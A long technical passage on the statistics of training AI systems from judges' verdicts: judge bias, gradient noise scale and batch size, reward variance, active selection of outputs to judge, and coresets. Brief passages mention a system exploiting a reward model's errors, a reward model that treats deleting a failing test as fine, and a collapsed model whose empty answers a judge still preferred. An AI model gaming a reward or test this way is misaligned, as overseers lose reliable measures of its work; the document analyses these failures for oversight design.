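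The assumption about bias is the hardest to defend. The theorems allow the bias to vary with the parameters, but a single limit on it must hold for every system that training might produce. Shi and colleagues similarly require their budget to hold whatever policies the system tries. In practice, developers measure a judge on the outputs of the current system. The weak judge of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi describe would have passed such a test more easily at the start of training than at the end, when 65% of the credit it newly gave was wrong.

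Suppose the judges in the one-dimensional example prefer short answers more strongly as they get used to shorter ones, so that the bias is 0.1 − *kx* instead of 0.1. The average gradient estimate becomes (1 − *k*)*x* + 0.1, and *x* settles at −0.1/(1 − *k*). The answers end up 0.2 units too short if *k* is 0.5, and 1 unit too short if *k* is 0.9. At *k* = 1, the pull back towards the right length disappears and the answers keep getting shorter indefinitely. Testing the judges at the start of training could not distinguish these cases, because *x* is 0 and the bias is exactly 0.1 in all of them.

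## How many judgements to use per update

A developer who can collect 100,000 judgements could make 1,000 updates with 100 judgements each, or 100 updates with 1,000 each. The second plan estimates each gradient more accurately and may finish sooner. But the model improves as much overall only if each update improves it ten times as much, which stops being true once the gradient estimates are accurate enough.

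### The gradient noise scale

Each judgement gives its own estimate of the gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compare the noise in these estimates with their average. The gradient noise scale is

*N* = *T*/|*G*|²,

where *T* is the variance of a single estimate, added up over all parameters, and |*G*| is the length of the average gradient. Averaging *B* judgements divides the variance by *B*, so with *N* judgements the remaining noise is typically as large as the gradient itself.

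In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the gradient is *x* and the noise variance is 1, so *N* is 1/*x*². *N* is 1 at a distance of 1 from the minimum and 100 at a distance of 0.1. Training therefore needs more judgements per update as it gets closer to the minimum.

A developer can measure *N* by comparing two batch sizes, because the squared length of a batch's gradient is on average |*G*|² + *T*/*B*. If the squared length averages 5 for batches of 100 and 1.4 for batches of 1,000, then *T* is 400, |*G*|² is 1 and *N* is 400.

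If the judges are biased, this measurement can mislead the developer. The biased gradient averages zero at the error floor, so *N* grows without limit, and the developer would buy more and more judgements when they no longer help.

### Steps against examples

Suppose the loss has the same curvature *h* in every direction. A step of size *g* along the average of *B* estimates changes the loss on average by

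−*g*|*G*|² + ½*hg*²|*G*|²(1 + *N*/*B*).

The first term is progress down the slope, and the second is the loss added by overshooting, which noise increases. The best step size is 1/(*h*(1 + *N*/*B*)), which lowers the loss by |*G*|²/(2*h*) divided by 1 + *N*/*B*. With an exact gradient, *N*/*B* would be zero, so training on *B* judgements per update takes 1 + *N*/*B* times as many updates as training on the exact gradient.

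Let *S*min be the number of updates that training would need with exact gradients. If *N* stays constant, the number of updates *S* and the number of judgements *E* are

*S* = *S*min(1 + *N*/*B*) and *E* = *BS* = *S*min(*B* + *N*).

As *B* shrinks, *E* approaches its minimum, *E*min = *N* × *S*min. So *S*/*S*min − 1 equals *N*/*B*, *E*/*E*min − 1 equals *B*/*N*, and multiplying them gives the relation that McCandlish and colleagues published:

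(*S*/*S*min − 1)(*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is *E*min/*S*min, the minimum number of judgements divided by the minimum number of updates. In this model, it equals the noise scale. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of both updates and judgements. At a tenth of this size, training takes 11 times the minimum number of updates but only 1.1 times the minimum number of judgements. At ten times this size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of updates and 11 times the minimum number of judgements.

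### The cheapest batch size

The critical batch size is a compromise between time and judgements, but it is rarely the cheapest choice. Increasing the batch slightly saves updates at a price of *B*²/*N* judgements per update saved. The developer should keep increasing it until this price equals *r*, the cost of one update divided by the cost of one judgement. The cheapest batch size is therefore

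*B* = √(*rN*).

Suppose *N* is 400, *S*min is 1,000 updates, and the system makes 100 updates a day. Judges work in parallel, so a larger batch doesn't slow the updates down. Each judgement costs $0.50. A day of training costs $1,250 for a small team that rents a few machines, and $80,000 for a company with a large cluster and a launch date to meet. An update therefore costs the team as much as 25 judgements, and the company as much as 1,600.

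| Judgements per update | Total judgements | Days | Total cost at $1,250 a day | Total cost at $80,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 | 50 | $312,500 | $4.25 million |
| 400 | 800,000 | 20 | $425,000 | $2.00 million |
| 800 | 1,200,000 | 15 | $618,750 | $1.80 million |

The team does best with 100 judgements per update and the company with 800. If judges were scarce enough to delay training, the larger batches would save less time than the table shows.

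### What judge noise does to the batch size

Let a pass count as +1 and a fail as −1, and let each gradient estimate be the verdict times a vector that depends only on the output. A random flip reverses the estimate without changing its length. The average squared length of an estimate, *T* + |*G*|², therefore stays the same, while the average gradient shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the flip rate. Dividing one by the other gives the new noise scale:

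*N*ₑ = (*N* + 1)/(1 − 2*e*)² − 1.

Unless *N* is very small, the critical batch size therefore grows by almost exactly the factor in the flip-rate rule. At a flip rate of 20%, it rises from 400 to about 1,110. The minimum number of judgements grows by the same factor, but the minimum number of updates doesn't change, provided the developer increases the step size to make up for the shorter gradient.

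Flipped judgements slow training more when batches are small. If 20% of judgements are flipped, training takes 2.6 times as many updates with 40 judgements per update, but only 1.16 times as many with 4,000, because the larger batch was already averaging out far more noise than necessary. Experiments on noise tolerance may disagree partly because they use different batch sizes.

The cheapest batch size grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the noise scale. In the example, it rises from 100 to about 167 for the team and from 800 to about 1,330 for the company. The team's total cost grows 2.4-fold, to $736,000, and the company's grows by half, to $2.7 million.

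Knowing the flip rate doesn't reduce these costs. Once training subtracts the average reward, the backward correction from Cai and colleagues increases the gradient and its noise by the same factor, so *N* doesn't change.

When wrong passes and wrong fails are not equally common, the noise scale is roughly proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)/*J*², where *q* is the share of outputs that pass and *J* is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Suppose 15% of outputs are correct and *J* is 0.3. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 60%, 14.5% of outputs pass. With the two rates swapped, 64.5% pass, and the critical batch size is about 1.8 times as large.

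Random errors that only slow learning still lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of updates. This could explain a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey. In code-generation training without noise, the final score was 20.8. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Assumptions and the first tests

The derivation covers only one step ahead and uses the best step size each time. It also assumes that judgements are independent, that the noise scale stays constant, and that the loss is close to a quadratic with the same curvature in every direction. None of these assumptions fully holds for real networks. McCandlish and colleagues give a version of the noise scale that weights each direction by its curvature, but it takes more computation. They also warn that cutting the step size by some factor often raises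 the measured noise scale by about the same factor.

To test the relation, they trained image classifiers, generative models and game-playing systems at many batch sizes and tuned the step size separately for each. They then counted the updates and examples needed to reach fixed levels of performance. The relation fitted the results well in most cases. The table compares the critical batch sizes from these fits with the simple noise scale, both averaged over training.

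| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Language model (Billion Word) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frames | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale predicts the rough batch size over a huge range, but it is off by a factor of ten for Dota and twenty for the autoencoder, so a developer couldn't safely rely on it alone to budget for expensive judgements. None of the tasks used human verdicts, so the absolute numbers are little help in deciding how many to collect.

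The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training, which suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them. In theory, the batch size should grow with the square root of the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that enlarging batches would save only about 4% for one image classifier, though some of their runs gained more.

### Tests on language models

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, directly measured the critical batch size of language models, the largest batch size that does not noticeably worsen the loss. They took saved versions of the OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters and trained copies of each on two billion more tokens at different batch sizes. During pretraining, the critical batch size rose quickly from near zero, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each.

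The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. The error is worse than it looks because Merrill and colleagues use a stricter definition than the original. A batch as large as the noise scale should already double the data needed, yet much larger batches did no visible harm. They point out that language models train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, while the 2018 derivation assumes plain SGD. Their advice to increase the batch size during training still agrees with the older theory. By doubling it twice, they reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

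Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue that the relation itself fails under a newer training schedule that keeps the step size constant for most of the run. According to the relation, a smaller batch always needs less data to reach a given loss. In their experiments with models of up to one billion parameters, this held only for high target losses. For lower ones, smaller batches needed more data. They propose a new formula that gives, for each target loss, a minimum batch size and a larger batch size that uses the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls.

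The error floor offers a simple explanation, since training with too small a batch at a constant step size can never reach a low loss. But Zhou and colleagues used the same step size for every batch size when they fitted their formula, whereas the 2018 derivation assumes the best one for each. Their results therefore do not refute the relation where developers tune the step size for each batch size.

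Reinforcement learning is closer to oversight. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with 64 to 4,096 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. They increased the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and compared how many responses each run used to reach 77% on two maths competitions.

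| Prompts per update | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 1,024 prompts reduced the number of updates with no visible increase in judged responses. Beyond that size, training used 60% more judged responses. The relation predicts a smoother rise, but Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, so the counts are coarse. The totals also leave out responses that the algorithm discarded before an update, although the checker had to score those too.

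Training time fell by only 29% between 128 and 1,024 prompts per update, even though the number of updates fell by a factor of eight. The hardware stayed the same, so each larger update took longer. The saving came mainly from generating many responses at once, which uses the processors more efficiently.

Tuning the step size mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts but kept the old step size, training used 67% more responses and took 42% longer. They also found that results depended on the total number of responses per update, not the number of prompts. Eight responses to each of 128 prompts worked about as well as sixteen to each of 64.

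The noise scale is less useful for some other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) studies systems that learn to predict the future reward of each action and finds little correlation between the estimated critical batch size and the best batch size.

### When an accurate reward model trains slowly

Training can also be slow when the learned signal has no random error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can improve very little per update even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

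Suppose a system gives a good answer with probability *p*, and a reward model assigns *r*₁ to good answers and *r*₀ to bad ones. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of a good answer is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀). A reward model that assigns 1 and 0 has the same accuracy as one that assigns 0.51 and 0.49, but it produces a gradient 50 times as large.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the spread of rewards across the outputs that the system produces for a prompt. In the example, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)². They prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this lower bound is ten times higher. They also show that low variance makes both the gradient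 and its rate of change small, so the system can't quickly move to a steeper region.

If the rewards were just on a small scale, multiplying them all by a constant would help. It helps less if the reward model clearly separates outputs that the system almost never produces but gives nearly equal rewards to its usual ones. The best reward model therefore depends on the system, since one that suits a weak system may give a stronger system's outputs almost identical scores.

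In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a high-quality reward model, instead of human preferences, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. With all the rewards on the same scale, the sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs.

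The perfectly accurate model improved the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Over the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the six models, the first pass's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two measures. With so few models, one of which was deliberately extreme, the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

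A second experiment with public reward models shows why high variance is not enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every system tested and produced the largest gains in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

High variance helps mainly early in training. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could fall as the system exploited the reward model's errors. The proofs that compare reward models also assume exact gradients and a simplified system with a separate parameter for every output. The result concerns gradient training. If a developer instead generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best, however small the differences between its rewards.

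Reward variance is useful only if it reflects real differences between outputs. If half of a system's outputs are good and a judge passes or fails each one, the observed variance of the verdicts is the same at every flip rate.

| Flip rate | Observed variance | From differences between outputs | From judge noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

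Judging some outputs twice separates the two parts, although systematic errors count as differences between outputs in this test.

In RLVR, dividing by a group's standard deviation amplifies small differences, but also noise. If all eight answers to a question are correct, the group should have no effect on training. But at a flip rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one answer that was wrongly rejected. If exactly one is rejected, it gets a normalised score of −2.6, and training pushes strongly against a correct answer.

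*Rate or Fate?* uses a model that ignores sampling noise to derive how wrong rejections affect late training. Without wrong rejections, the spread within groups shrinks as the system improves, and dividing by that spread keeps the updates large. The share of bad outputs is then inversely proportional to the square of the number of updates, so cutting it a hundredfold takes about 10 times as many updates. With wrong rejections, the spread never vanishes and the share is inversely proportional to the number of updates, so the same cut takes about 100 times as many.

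## Choosing which outputs to judge

After deciding how many judgements to buy, a developer must choose which outputs to have judged. Uniform sampling gives every output the same chance of being chosen. The developer can instead give some outputs a higher chance and record the probabilities. A third option is to skip random sampling, rank the outputs by how uncertain the reward model's scores are, and have only the most uncertain ones judged.

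Active selection is any method that uses what a model has learned so far to decide which outputs to judge next. It can make each judgement more useful, but it also makes the judged outputs unrepresentative.

### Correcting for unequal probabilities

Suppose a pool contains *N* outputs and the verdict on output *i* is *v*ᵢ. The developer draws one output, picking *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and records *v*ᵢ/(*Nq*ᵢ) instead of *v*ᵢ. An output that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. Averaged over all possible draws, the recorded value is

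Σ *q*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ/(*Nq*ᵢ) = Σ *v*ᵢ/*N*,

which is the true average verdict. This inverse-probability estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the probabilities are, as long as every output has some chance of being drawn. Averaging *n* independent draws keeps it unbiased and divides its variance by *n*.

The variance of one draw is

(1/*N*²) Σ *v*ᵢ²/*q*ᵢ − (average verdict)²,

and only the first term depends on the probabilities. Since these add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

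(Σ |*v*ᵢ|)² ≤ (Σ *v*ᵢ²/*q*ᵢ)(Σ *q*ᵢ) = Σ *v*ᵢ²/*q*ᵢ,

with equality when *q*ᵢ is proportional to |*v*ᵢ|. So the best plan draws each output in proportion to the size of its verdict. If no verdict is negative, every draw then gives exactly the right answer. Nobody can follow this plan, because it requires knowing the verdicts in advance, but a developer can approximate it with predictions.

If verdicts are yes-or-no and output *i* fails with predicted probability *p*ᵢ, the expected value of *v*ᵢ² is *p*ᵢ, so the best sampling probability *q*ᵢ is proportional to √*p*ᵢ. Suppose a tenth of outputs look suspicious and fail 25% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. The developer should judge a suspicious output five times as often as an ordinary one, even though it is 25 times as likely to fail. This needs 44% fewer judgements than uniform sampling to estimate the failure rate equally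 well. Sampling in proportion to *p*ᵢ itself gives exactly the same variance as uniform sampling.

### An example with ten outputs

Ten code changes contain 20 bugs. Eight changes have one bug each, one has four and one has eight, so the average is two per change. A reviewer counts the bugs in whichever change is drawn. The table gives the probability of drawing each change under each of five sampling plans.

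| Plan | Each one-bug change | Four-bug change | Eight-bug change | Variance of one draw | Judgements needed, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Ideal | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | a single draw |
| Good guess | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Bad guess | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 61.5 | 12.8 |
| Half uniform, half bad guess | 0.095 | 0.185 | 0.055 | 9.3 | 1.9 |

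In the good-guess case, the developer notices that two changes look risky but can't tell which is worse. This partial knowledge alone cuts the number of judgements by more than three quarters.

In the bad guess, the developer mistakes the worst change, which has eight bugs, for a trivial one. The estimate is still unbiased, but nearly all of its variance comes from the small probability of drawing that change. In ten draws, there is a 90% chance of never seeing it, and the estimate then falls between 1.1 and 1.5. If it is drawn, that draw counts as 80 bugs and the estimate jumps to about 9. Until that happens, the recorded values are close together, so the usual standard error is small and doesn't reveal the problem.

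Making half of the draws uniform limits the damage. No output's probability can then fall below half its uniform value, so no verdict counts more than twice as much as it would under uniform sampling.

### Judging only the uncertain outputs

Suppose a reward model is confident about 900 of 1,000 outputs, of which 95% are good, and uncertain about the other 100, of which half are good. The true pass rate is 90.5%. A developer who judges only the 100 uncertain outputs will see a pass rate of 50%, even if every verdict is correct. No weighting can fix this estimate, because the other 900 outputs had no chance of being judged.

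If the developer instead takes 50 draws from the uncertain outputs and 50 from the whole pool, the inverse-probability estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is 3.0 points, only slightly above the 2.9 for uniform sampling, and more than half of the judgements go to outputs the reward model is uncertain about.

The weights need an adjustment when the developer never judges the same output twice, because each draw changes the probabilities of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive an unbiased estimator for this case. If the developer judges *n* of *N* outputs, and the one chosen at draw *k* had probability *q*ₖ among those remaining, its verdict gets the weight

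1 + ((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *k*)) × (1/((*N* − *k* + 1)*q*ₖ) − 1).

With uniform draws, which need no correction, every weight is 1. The weights also approach 1 as the sample grows to cover the pool. A deterministic rule doesn't allow this correction, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest following the rule most of the time and drawing uniformly otherwise. They also checked 15 highly cited papers on active selection for image models. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

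### Measuring and training need different samples

A biased sample can still be good to learn from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the difference between two scores, where *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the first output. This is 0.25 when the judge is equally likely to choose either output and 0.09 when *p* is 90%, so the closer comparison gives about 2.8 times as much information.

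Careless errors can cancel this advantage, since judges may make more of them on close comparisons. If the flip rate is 30% on the close comparison and 10% on the lopsided one, the information falls to 0.040 and 0.035 respectively, so the two are almost equally informative.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether correcting the bias with weights improves training. It did when they fitted a straight line to curved data, because the actively chosen points were unusual and, without weights, pulled the line away from the best fit for the whole population. They also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify images of digits. The weights removed the bias from estimates of its loss without making them noisier, but training with the weights gave slightly worse results on new images.

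They attribute this to two biases that partly cancelled. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while the selected examples are harder than average, which makes the loss too high. Removing only the second bias left the first uncorrected. The line could overfit only slightly, so the selection bias had little to cancel.

How the developer selects outputs should therefore depend on what the judgements are for. To estimate a pass rate that will inform a release, or to compare two versions, the developer needs to know each output's probability of selection and weight the judgements accordingly. Judgements used only to train a large model can come from active selection without weights, provided the developer checks the result on a separate random sample. If the same judgements will serve both purposes, the developer should record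 the probability of every draw, which takes almost no extra work.

Developers can also use active selection when measuring a model. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) selects which test examples to label and then removes the resulting bias. It derives separate selection rules for testing, because the best examples for measuring a model are not the best for training it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed by using a smaller model than the one under test to make the predictions that guide selection. It also points out that an unlucky selection is hard to notice, because a developer normally runs such a test once and doesn't know the true value.

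### Selecting which responses to compare

Christiano and colleagues already used active selection in their 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. They trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) dates the formal theory for language models to about 2023. Several later methods adapt D-optimal design, a classical rule for picking the queries expected to shrink the region of plausible parameters the most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, cautions that such methods often treat the reward model as approximately linear around its current state. How well this works for deep networks is still unclear.

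Two experiments from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt. A reward model with several output heads estimated the quality of each answer, and the spread between the heads' estimates measured the model's uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two answers, a large language model judged them, and the reward model learned from the judgement before the next batch.

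The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.008 for the DPO model and 0.02 for the reward model could be due to chance.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain of the trained model | Gain of the reward model |
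|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse trained model than choosing at random, and did not clearly improve the reward model. Choosing pairs of outputs with a large expected gap between them worked far better. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original dataset.

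DPO uses the preferred answer as an example to imitate and the rejected one as an example to avoid. The calculation that close comparisons carry the most information concerns only learning the scores, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. Melikidze and colleagues found that the rules that look for the best answer often paired two strong answers, which gives the model little to distinguish. Verdicts are also wrong less often when the gap between the two answers is wide.

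The rule in the last row of the table assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no verdicts. Its result suggests that part of the gain doesn't depend on judging. But the rule did poorly for reward models and with two alternatives to DPO. Much of the trained models' gain was on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of human preference, with smaller improvements in maths and in following instructions.

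In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where all candidate answers come from the system in training. Their rule first picks the prompts on which the system's answers vary most, and then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the system's own implied scores. They compared this rule with choosing pairs at random on four models of up to seven billion parameters, usually with three runs per setting.

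Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. With a strong reward model as the judge, a small Qwen model trained for harmlessness beat its starting version 61.5% of the time with active selection and 60.9% with random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it won 66.4% of the time with active selection and 85.1% with random pairs.

Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With two of the judges, some runs that selected outputs at random collapsed, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The problem didn't show up in win rates. In one run, Gemma ended up giving only empty answers, yet the judge still preferred them more than 70% of the time.

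Both rules favour large gaps, so the gap alone can't explain the disagreement, but the source of the candidates may. Thirty models of very different sizes produce answers of very different quality, so a rule can select pairs with wide gaps. Answers from one small model are more alike, so a random pair is nearly as good as a selected one. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied only the source of the answers. Both also used models as judges. Oh and colleagues add that they tested only one active rule, and that much larger models could behave differently.

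### Selecting solutions to check step by step

Selecting outputs by uncertainty has worked better for training models that check reasoning. A process reward model predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. Its training data is expensive because someone has to find the first wrong step in every solution. An early project had people do this for 75,000 questions.

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a process reward model 32 output heads. The model scores every step of a solution. A larger reasoning model then judges the solution only if the reward model's average confidence in some step is below 95%, or if the heads disagree by more than a small threshold. The procedure ignores steps after the first predicted error.

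On 100,000 maths solutions, this selection method used half the judgements to match training on the full set, and it scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random selection of the same number. The researchers chose the thresholds after trying a grid of values on the same benchmark, which somewhat inflates the result, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

They then applied the model to more than a million new solutions and kept the uncertain 60% for judging and further training. The final model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It beat one earlier model by 0.7 points with 20% of that model's estimated judging cost, and another by 1.5 points with 6% of that model's estimated cost.

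Selecting outputs by the reward model's uncertainty is better suited to checking proof steps than to judging general preferences. A step in a proof is usually right or wrong, so a good judge can resolve the model's uncertainty about it. When the model is uncertain which of two pleasant answers is better, there may be no definite answer for it to learn.

But selecting outputs by the reward model's uncertainty misses its confident mistakes. If the model has learned from a judge with a blind spot that deleting a failing test is fine, it will be confident about every deletion, and this method will never send one to a better judge. Choosing a share of the outputs at random would send that judge some of the deletions.

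### Asking for rankings

The developer can also ask for more than a yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, because it has two possible outcomes. Ranking four items and marking where the good ones end has 4! × 5 = 120 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 6.9 bits.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared such queries for learning which words are positive. They timed real people answering each kind of query, but simulated the answers from existing ratings. The last column of the table is the number of queries multiplied by the time for each.

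| Query | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking cuts the number of queries by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word from four is slightly faster overall, although each answer gives less information. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let the algorithm choose the query with the most expected information per second, the time saved rose to more than 57%.

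The balance between pairwise comparisons and full rankings may differ for long outputs, because reading four code changes takes a reviewer far longer than putting them in order. Comparing the four changes as two separate pairs yields at most two bits, while ranking all four yields up to 4.6 bits for the same amount of reading. However, the simulated judges made mistakes according to a simple formula, and real reviewers may become less careful as the lists get longer.

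### Training on a subset of the judged outputs

Once the verdicts are in, the developer can also choose which judged outputs to use in each update. This saves computation, not judgements.

The simplest choice is whether to draw examples with or without replacement. Most training code shuffles the examples, uses each one once and shuffles again, which is sampling without replacement. Take a system with one parameter *x* and two judged examples, one pulling it towards 1 and the other towards −1, so that the best value is 0. With a step size of 0.1 and independent draws, *x* settles into a variance of 0.053, as in the earlier calculation of the error floor. With shuffling, each pass contains both pulls, which nearly cancel. Only a disturbance of 0.1² = 0.01 is left after each pass, and the variance at the end of a pass settles at

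0.1⁴/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 0.0003,

about 180 times lower. For smooth, strongly convex losses in general, the squared distance from the minimum after *K* passes through *N* examples falls roughly as 1/(*NK*²) with shuffling and 1/(*NK*) with independent draws, if the developer shrinks the step size suitably.

Shuffling only brings training closer to the best fit for the *judged* examples. That fit still differs from the best fit for all outputs because of sampling variance, and training repeats any wrong verdict on every pass. Shuffling also has no effect in a system that trains on fresh outputs at each update and never reuses them.

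A coreset is a small weighted subset of the training examples whose combined gradient stays close to that of the full set. CRAIG, a method from 2020, builds one by matching every example to the selected example with the most similar gradient. It adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the match, and weights each by the number of examples matched to it.

Suppose five judged examples have gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −2.0 and −2.2, with an average of −0.24. The subset {1.0, −2.0}, with weights of 3 and 2, gives an average of −0.20 at 40% of the computation. The error can't exceed the average distance *d* between the examples and the subset members that represent them, which is 0.08 here. If *d* stays below some limit throughout training, the subset acts like a judge with a small bias. Under the conditions of Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem, training without other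 noise then converges at its usual rate to an excess loss of at most *d*²/(2*μ*). The gradients change during training, so the developer has to reselect the subset to keep *d* small.

The gradients depend on the verdicts, so a developer who wants to match the gradients exactly must judge every example first. Coresets therefore suit cases where training is expensive and judging is cheap.

In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. They note that processors can generate many answers at once, but that training on those answers soon exhausts the memory. With a three-billion-parameter model, they ran out of memory above 32 answers per processor. Their method generates a large group of answers to each prompt, scores them all and trains only on the subset whose scores have the largest variance. To justify this, they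 cite Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows learning.

The best subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring answers and some of the lowest-scoring ones, because swapping an answer nearer the middle for a more extreme one on the same side of the mean cannot reduce the variance. So the algorithm sorts the scores, tries every split between top and bottom, and keeps the one with the highest variance. With pass-or-fail scores, it takes equal numbers of passes and fails if there are enough of both.

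A system trained on a selected subset of its scored answers reached the standard algorithm's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster across six combinations of model, task and hardware. In a typical setting, it trained on 16 of 64 answers. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers worked worse, because the system then had no failures to learn from. Generating more than 128 answers per prompt also lowered performance for a given training time. In the four single-processor settings, the standard algorithm generated and scored only as many answers as it trained on, so the faster method needed more verdicts per update there, up to four times as many except in one case, where it needed eight times as many.

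Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best subset quickly, but they give no convergence guarantee. In basic policy-gradient training with normalised pass-or-fail scores, the size of the update from a prompt is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of passes among the answers used. If 8 of 64 answers pass, selecting all 8 and a random 8 of the fails raises this factor from 0.33 to 0.50. This selection bias leaves the average direction of the prompt's update unchanged but gives prompts with rare passes or rare fails more influence relative to the others.

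The selection also concentrates the checker's errors. Suppose all 64 answers are correct and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of them. The algorithm will usually keep all of the roughly six rejected answers, so wrong verdicts will make up nearly 40% of the 16 training examples. Random selection would leave the share at 10%.

### What selection costs

Active selection is worthwhile only if it saves more in judging than it costs in scoring. Let a judgement cost *j*, let scoring one candidate cost *s*, and suppose the developer scores *m* candidates for every one judged. If selection reduces the number of judgements to a share *r*, it lowers the total cost when

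*ms* < *j*(1/*r* − 1).

If selection halves the number of judgements needed, scoring the *m* candidates has to cost less than one judgement. If it cuts the number to one sixth, scoring them can cost as much as five judgements. If selection doesn't reduce the number of judgements, scoring only adds to the total cost.

Duan and colleagues scored fewer than two candidates for every one judged, and the scoring model only read each solution, while the judge wrote out its reasoning. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 answers per prompt to find one pair, so their method saves money only if judgements are expensive. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, a cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs.

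That 20-fold difference matters less when people do the judging. If the processor costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.14, roughly as much as one of the cheaper human comparisons above. That selection rule also didn't improve the results, which is a stronger objection to it.

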